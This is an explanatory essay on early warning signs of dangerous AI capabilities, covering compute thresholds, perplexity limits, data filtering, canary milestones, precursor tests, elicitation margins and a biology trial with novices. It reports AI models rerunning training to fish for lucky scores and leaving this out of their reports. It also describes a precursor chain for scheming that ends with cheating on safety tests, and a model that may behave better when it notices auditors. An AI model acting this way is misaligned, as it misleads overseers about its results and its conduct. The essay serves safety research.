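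Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after equal training time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by luck, and their own reasoning showed that this would inflate the score. Claude Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. An outsider who used such models to look for promising combinations would have to check every claimed success.

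The trial covers one method and two models, so its results are weak evidence about AI research in general. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, which describes the combination, but neither matched the original method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Similarly, the first versions that the transformer's inventors built were no better than an LSTM.

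These results came within weeks of AI proofs of famous conjectures, which also combined existing ideas. Part of the explanation may be how easily results can be checked. Lean can check a step in a proof quickly and with certainty, so a model can make thousands of wrong attempts and still succeed. A new training method takes hours of chip time to test, and the result depends partly on luck. If this is right, AI will find new combinations soonest where a computer can check them quickly, including in the search for software flaws.

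## Inputs as warning signs of dangerous capabilities

Developers can't test a model before it exists, but they have to gather chips and data for it months in advance. Regulators and laboratories have therefore looked for warning signs among the inputs. Developers know a model's compute and training data before training starts. A third measure, prediction error, becomes available during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions or use a computer.

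### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's most serious risks.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump withdrew the order in January 2025. That September, California used the same threshold in its law SB 53, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since passed laws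 on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers plan their compute in advance, and outsiders can roughly check the amount from the chips and the length of the run. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, as the scaling laws suggest. Thresholds also spare small companies, which can't afford that much compute. At the rental prices behind MIT FutureTech's estimate for 2026, 10^26 operations cost about $105 million and 10^25 about $10 million. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

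The filter would have missed some of the earlier jumps. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about 30 times less than the European threshold. DeepSeek-R1 is a fairer test, because the AI Act already contained its threshold when R1 came out in January 2025. R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

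The training that turned V3 into R1 added about 5% to the compute used. R1 did about as well as o1 on a hard mathematics exam, yet its total training compute was only about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would need evidence other than compute.

### How a threshold ages

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply to that post notes that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable,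 may have used more. If they did, California's threshold of 10^26 operations still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses others that were at the frontier when they came out.

Better algorithms explain much of this. Take an ability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. By December 2026, 37 months later, a developer would need

10^26 ÷ 2^(37 ÷ 8) = 4 × 10^24 operations, if the requirement halves every 8 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, or

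10^26 ÷ 6^(37 ÷ 12) = 4 × 10^23 operations, if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated.

The two estimates differ tenfold, and each is very uncertain. But by either estimate, the ability that worried the US government in 2023 now falls below both the European and American thresholds.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. By the same two estimates, a tenfold cut would offset only 15 to 27 months of progress, after which lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

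In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused the security incident at Hugging Face that later contributed to the delay of Astra. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

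Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments and producing training data also use a great deal of it. Regulators could therefore measure a company's total compute instead of its largest run, though they would learn less about any particular model.

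This is a bigger problem for proposed international agreements, many of which rely on inspectors finding and monitoring every large cluster of chips. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough for a dangerous model, if they aren't already. The reply is less pessimistic. Its guesses are that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods from 2026 are three times as efficient, so an equally good model would still take 10^26 operations. Who is right depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, which outsiders cannot know while companies keep the figures for individual models secret.

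### Perplexity as a yardstick

If algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can buy, it may be better to measure the pretrained model itself. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by perplexity. This is the prediction error L from pretraining in another form:

perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10% to the three tokens that actually come next. Its errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46, so its perplexity is e^1.46 = 4.3. A perfect predictor would score 1, while this model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

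Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity, which is L, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The first two figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the next two from 机器之心. The other columns follow from these figures if the logarithms are natural.

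| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In the same passage, Pachocki predicted "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but added, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). As foresight,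 this is weaker than a combination flag because it gives a level for one input without naming an ability. A laboratory could pause because of it, but would not know which safeguard to build.

Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

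Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, has the advantage that it can keep falling for years, whereas models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. It reflects general ability, so it might give some warning of skills that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

### A sudden acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. That ratio is uncertain, with a range of roughly four to ten.

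The choice between the two rates matters for anyone planning around Pachocki's range. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in

0.032 ÷ 0.156 = 0.2 years at the new rate, or early February 2027, and

0.032 ÷ 0.022 = 1.5 years at the old one, or spring 2028.

The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once. If so, the steep line reflects a temporary catch-up, and progress should slow again. A slower fall over the next few models would support this explanation.

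The measurement itself could also be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test sample was small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. That change came well before 2026, so it can't easily explain a bend in February of that year, though it may have distorted the line before the bend.

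Anthropic's figures offer a partial check. Its models' prediction error, measured on a different scale, fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November its best released model had reached 0.237 and its best internal one 0.225. Since April, then, the error had fallen at about 0.022 a year counting only released models, barely faster than before, or 0.043 a year counting the internal one, about twice the old rate. The released models are the closer comparison because METR's sevenfold figure excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. Their slight acceleration suggests that much of the change was particular to OpenAI.

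### What a limit on perplexity would miss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI dated 4 December, Kaplan (2026) calls prediction error an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The most basic is that prediction error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which made o1 and its successors possible. The table uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

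| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Anyone watching only this measure in 2024 would have seen no sign of the jump to reasoning models. METR's analysis points to the opposite mismatch in 2026, when prediction error fell much faster but the capability index did not speed up to match. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) suggests also watching how much of model development AI does itself and whether monitoring is improving.

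The second drawback is that a developer could easily make its score worse. For example, it could change how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The model would then seem further from the limit but might do just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost the developer almost nothing, whereas making the finished model do worse on ability tests would leave it with a worse product to sell.

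Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models have the same total error of 1.2 on a long word. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their errors per token are 0.6 and 0.4, and the second appears much closer to a limit. Dividing total error by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

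Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models that went through their later training together, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Four models is a small sample, and the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the auditors. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it.

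The first two objections seem to me decisive against perplexity as the only limit, and neither counts against companies publishing it.

### Withholding data

A developer can also try to prevent an ability by leaving out the data it depends on. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%. The share of the improvement that survived the removal was

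(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 83%.

This fits the AI Security Institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general skill. Moonshot could not remove the programming training without ruining the product.

Inputs may be better warning signs in biology, because some of the hazardous knowledge is specific facts found in fairly few documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's accuracy above chance by about a third, with little effect on its other abilities.

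O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a stronger result in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents that a filter had marked as hazardous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed material, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The filtering also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail much sooner.

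But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a user with a search tool might supply what the developer had withheld. The models were also small, each trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations, several thousand times less than 10^26. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains in the training data. Filtering seems to work best where an ability depends on facts that are rare and hard to infer, and Moonshot's result suggests that it is much less effective against a general skill.

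### Combinations that no single developer controls

Biological risk depends on several ingredients from different suppliers. A language model can explain methods and help solve laboratory problems. A biological design tool is a model trained on proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and it can predict what a sequence does or propose a new one. DNA synthesis companies turn a sequence in a computer file into physical DNA. A person still needs equipment and practical skill to use it.

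Compute thresholds written for language models fit biological design tools badly. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 45 times less than California's threshold. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much, but Trump had withdrawn the order a month before the model's release.

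Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion works as a safeguard. Further training on the genomes of such viruses improved the model's predictions for related viruses it had not seen, though its performance on one practical task remained only slightly better than chance. Excluding data is a weaker safeguard when the weights are public and the missing data are available elsewhere.

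DNA orders are a better place to watch, because a design has to become a physical molecule before it can hurt anyone. Many synthesis companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether design tools could defeat this check. Working only on computers, they used public tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern and ran more than 70,000 variants through four screening programs. Some programs missed many of them. The team told the suppliers before publishing, and the improved programs caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers had identified a dangerous combination of two ingredients, tested it and fixed most of the weakness before any known misuse.

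| Ingredient | Who could notice misuse | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Language model run by a company | The company, from conversations | What the user orders or builds |
| Language model with public weights | Usually nobody | Any of its use |
| Biological design tool | Its host, if it runs online | Use of downloaded copies |
| DNA synthesis | The company that fills the order | The customer's conversations and orders elsewhere |

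No one in the table sees the whole combination. A government office could receive reports of suspicious customers from both AI developers and DNA companies and look for names that appear in both, but it would need legal authority to hold such records and rules to protect the many researchers with good reasons for their questions. It would also get no reports about models that people run on their own computers. In those cases, the DNA supplier may be the only outsider who could notice something suspicious. But laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the makers of those machines would have to build in screening.

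## Tests for precursors of dangerous capabilities

Developers can estimate only roughly what a finished model can do from its compute, data and prediction error, so they also test the model itself. A test for a dangerous ability can come too late, since a model that passes it is already dangerous. Testers therefore look for precursors, which are easier abilities that tend to come first. This works only if testers know which abilities are precursors and how long the dangerous one takes to follow.

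### The canaries method

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge proposed a way to find similar warning signs in AI. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, describes three steps:

1. Experts list milestones on the way to some important event. Few people know the milestones on the way to human-level AI, so it is better to ask machine-learning researchers what their everyday methods can't do, and to turn each limitation into a milestone.
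2. The experts draw a map, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would make progress on B more likely.
3. They pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries, because progress on them should soon lead to progress on many others.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. The interviews produced 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, so they tried out only the first step with experts. This is the part of their map around flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new tasks:

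| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Flexible memory | Raw input is too bulky to store, so a memory needs compact summaries |
| Flexible memory | Reinterpreting old data | A system has to retrieve an old conclusion to revise it |
| Flexible memory | Learning from changing data | New data have to update what the system has stored |
| Flexible memory | Learning continually | The same |
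| Flexible memory | Acting where rewards come late | The system has to remember what it did earlier |
| Flexible memory | Reasoning by analogy | A comparison requires recalling earlier observations |

Flexible memory, which had five outgoing arrows, was one of the two canaries of 2020. The other was symbol-like representations, the ability to split an input into separate parts that can be recombined, as words and algebraic symbols can. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematics and concept formation all depended on it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, added a third, "positing unobservables", which means using concepts for things that nobody can see in a scene, such as a person's intention. They thought it was important for reasoning about causes.

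### How the canaries did

Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that only tracking the method's predictions would show how accurate it was. They gave no dates and no tests for the canaries, so the scores below are rough judgements.

| Canary | What should follow | What had happened by late 2026 | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations | Grammar, mathematics, concepts | Models write fluently and have proved famous conjectures | Little, because nobody could tell when models had it |
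| Flexible memory | Continual learning, acting where rewards come late | Agents work for hours, helped by long working memory and notes | Some |
| Positing unobservables | Reasoning about causes | Agents trace an error message back to a hidden flaw | Little, for the same reason as the first |

GPT-3 already wrote grammatical English when it came out in May 2020, three months before Cremer and Whittlestone presented their work at a workshop. Either it had symbol-like representations that nobody had noticed, or grammar did not require them. In both cases, someone waiting for the first canary would have missed the change.

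Flexible memory did better as a canary. Google announced a model with a working memory of a million tokens in February 2024, six months before an AI system in DARPA's contest found its first real flaw. Someone who took the canary seriously would have paid attention to the announcement. But the canary was only a component flag, because it didn't specify which abilities longer memory would help produce. Continual learning is hard to score, because it's unclear whether an agent that rereads its own notes counts.

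The map also reflected what experts in 2020 disliked about neural networks. One of the 34 milestones was "scalability", meaning the ability to learn new things without a disproportionate increase in data, parameters and computing power. Developers have since made much of their progress by supplying more of all three. A list of limitations can easily include problems that researchers would like to fix but that turn out not to need fixing.

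The 2021 paper also sketched a narrower example about attempts to manipulate voters. If the people who run such campaigns report that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, then fluent language is the bottleneck and progress in language processing is the canary. Chatbots have removed that obstacle since 2022. But the powerful AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted for 2024 to 2026 mostly did not appear, so language was probably not the only bottleneck.

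Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledged that progress on a canary could lead to the later milestones so quickly that nobody has time to prepare, and that a good map might help researchers build the capabilities it is meant to give warning of. They preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested a low bar for calling something a canary.

### Thresholds and the skills below them

The large AI companies use a related idea, the capability threshold, in their safety frameworks. A threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a company promises stronger protections. OpenAI's framework sets levels called High and Critical for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a High rating triggers tighter security and, before a public release, safeguards against misuse, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This version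 dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI described it as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The tests mostly measure lesser skills than the dangerous capabilities themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that in biology, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. OpenAI also keeps a list of abilities that it thinks might become dangerous but that need more research before anyone can measure them.

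In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, which is lower than the Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, the company starts an assessment and applies proportionate protections before the model reaches the critical one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed steps. In its first policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development if it could not put the right protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) publicly logs the changes since. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced published reports that estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better.

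Critics have complained that the thresholds are vague. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's original framework that reasonable observers could apply differently. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing such thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities".

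Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define precursors as skills without which the dangerous act is impossible. They compare an AI model to a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to pick the lock, which takes skill with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination. They borrow the approach from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that could lead to an accident. For scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, their chain starts with the AI's ability to reason about itself. It continues with reasoning about human oversight and lying about its abilities, and ends with cheating on safety tests unnoticed.

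If a skill is necessary for a dangerous ability, a developer can rule out that ability in a model that lacks the skill. Finding the skill is less informative, because the model may still lack other skills the ability requires. But developers can be wrong about which skills are necessary. Researchers who warned in 2018 about AI finding software flaws expected it to learn from patterns in past flaws. A tester who treated that skill as necessary would have felt reassured while general models learned to program and found flaws that way.

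Pistillo and Stix also want companies to report precursors to government AI institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them. Their review of practice in 2024 shows the need for this, since OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o's risks on 8 August, 86 days after releasing the model on 14 May.

Even with good tests, a negative result gets harder to defend as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as if the threshold might have been crossed. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused internal work with the model wherever its stricter security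 rules were not yet in place (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Taking precautions until a dangerous capability can be ruled out is sensible, though it will produce more false alarms.

### Elicitation and the safety margin

A test measures what a model does for the tester, which may be less than it would do for a more skilful user. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and the developer counts the task as passed at 10%. With one attempt the model fails the test. But if a user can tell a good answer from a bad one and tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is

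1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, including picking the best of several answers and letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. Other companies may do less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found rules on accountability in 12 company policies, but rules on elicitation in only seven.

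Even good elicitation can use only the methods that exist at the time of the test. Companies have therefore left a margin and acted before a model reaches the dangerous level. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set a "6x scaling buffer" so that the tests would give warning while a model was still about one-sixth of the dangerous size. A later version, since replaced, gave no number and allowed ordinary protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

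Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, provide a way to check whether six is enough. They looked at methods that developers add after the main training and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute a plain model would need to match this one's performance with the added method. If a calculator lets a model trained with 10^24 operations match a plain model trained with 5 × 10^24, the gain is 5. The table gives some of their estimates.

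| Method | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Practice with a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
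| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the methods they studied had a gain above 5. Now take a model that just satisfies the old margin, so that a dangerous model would need six times its compute. After the company has released it, somebody invents a method with a gain of 5. The remaining margin is

6 ÷ 5 = 1.2.

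If the new method is instead worth as much as step-by-step prompting, the remaining margin is

6 ÷ 9 = 0.67,

so the model is past the danger level without any new training. Two methods worth 5 each would take it past by a factor of about four if their gains multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that they usually don't, because several methods may fix the same weakness.

Training for reasoning allows a newer, very rough estimate. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining, scores 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3, whose prediction error is about the same as GPT-4o's, score 15.5 and 22 points above it. OpenAI has not published the compute for these models. Suppose GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4o, so that 10 points on the index are worth a factor of 10. The gains from reasoning training are then

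o1: 10^(15.5 ÷ 10) = 35

o3: 10^(22 ÷ 10) = 158.

If GPT-4.5 took only five times as much compute, the figures fall to 12 and 34, which are still well above six. Both figures assume that a straight line drawn through a single pair of models continues beyond them, so only the comparison with six deserves any trust.

Any single gain can mislead, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. A gain can also be huge because extra training compute hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT's training at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests. Similarly, a method that improves arithmetic may not improve performance in biology.

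Still, a fixed margin of six was too small for progress that had already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such margins. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available methods, treating the result as a lower bound, and acting at a capability level below the one that causes concern. They also suggest watching how customers use a model after release. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with one whose weights anyone can download, so a downloadable model needs a margin large enough for every method people will ever invent to improve it.

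### Whether a high score means a real danger

A margin can also be wrong in the other direction if a model does well on tests but gives little help in practice. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

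The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and equipment but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

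| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. The experts and practised forecasters had overestimated how well both groups would do, by a factor of five for the group with AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, which a beginner has no way of noticing. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

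But so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The forecasters had expected the AI group to do 2.25 times as well (27 ÷ 12). The trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so they could still be right about the ratio even though they were wrong about both percentages.

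Participants with AI did somewhat better on the finer measurements. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped modestly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this estimate as a worst case, since newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. The trial also provides no evidence on how much AI would help a trained biologist.

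Knowledge was a real precursor but not the last obstacle. A written test would have provided a warning well before the models gave beginners much practical help. That is how an early warning should work, but no one could have told from the test how early it was.

### Frequent tests and sudden changes

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. These positions are compatible, because a judgment about the current model can be correct without showing what the next model or tool will add.

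The best argument for the tests is that they help companies discover dangerous abilities, or their precursors, sooner. Suppose a precursor appears six months before the dangerous ability. A company that tests every six months will find the precursor three months late on average, which leaves three months to prepare, and sometimes almost none. A company that tests every month will find it two weeks late on average and always have at least five months to prepare. If the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, neither company gets a warning, but the one that tests monthly discovers the problem after about two weeks on average instead of three months.

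OpenAI's experience with Astra was close to that last case. The company reached its conclusion after only a few days of tests, but it had not yet released the model, so it could still strengthen the protections.

The earlier cases support Mowshowitz's doubt equally well, because a test covers only the combinations that someone has thought to try. A laboratory that tested its models on mathematics every week in 2021, but always asked for the answer straight away, would have seen slow progress and missed what the same models could do when they wrote out their working. Similarly, GPT-3 achieved its best results only when the prompt contained solved examples. In both cases, trying a wider range of prompts would have helped, but testing more often would not have.

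### What a better watch would include

Most tests are scheduled at fixed intervals or around the release of a new model. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because rushed tests had led to poor elicitation. The earlier cases suggest that models should also be retested when a new method or tool appears. When step-by-step prompting became public in January 2022, every existing large model immediately became better at mathematics. A company that retested its old models that week would have learned this at almost no cost.

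Retesting can also cover combinations. Suppose a company has ten tools and methods that might make a model more dangerous, such as a search engine, agent software or a specialised biology model. There are 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, or 165 combinations in all. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra at the British institute's hardest simulated network cost $168, so ten attempts with each combination would cost

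165 × 10 × $168 = $277,200.

That is a small sum for a company that spends many millions on training. The testing would catch combinations that people overlook only because different teams work on the parts, though not one that includes an eleventh tool nobody has listed. The testers should also run each combination on models of several sizes, because its effect can depend on size. Solved examples, for instance, made GPT-3's smallest version worse and its largest one better. A rising trend across sizes would be a warning even if no current model is dangerous.

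A negative result is more useful if the testers record what stopped the model. In the novice trial, one obstacle was wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology models have since reduced such errors. Another was manual skill, which participants picked up from videos. Software that automates laboratory work might make that skill less important. These obstacles are better canaries than flexible memory was, because testers found them by watching an attempt fail and someone can check whether they remain. Cremer and Whittlestone's method could start from a list of such obstacles instead of from interviews about the limits of neural networks.

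Some combinations involve ingredients from different companies, such as one company's strong model and another's unpublished method for getting more out of it. Neither company's tests would reveal the combined ability. A government institute that received both companies' reports of precursors, as Pistillo and Stix propose, could notice the match and ask for a joint test. It would need to keep the reports secret, because a description of a missing ingredient would also help anyone trying to supply it.

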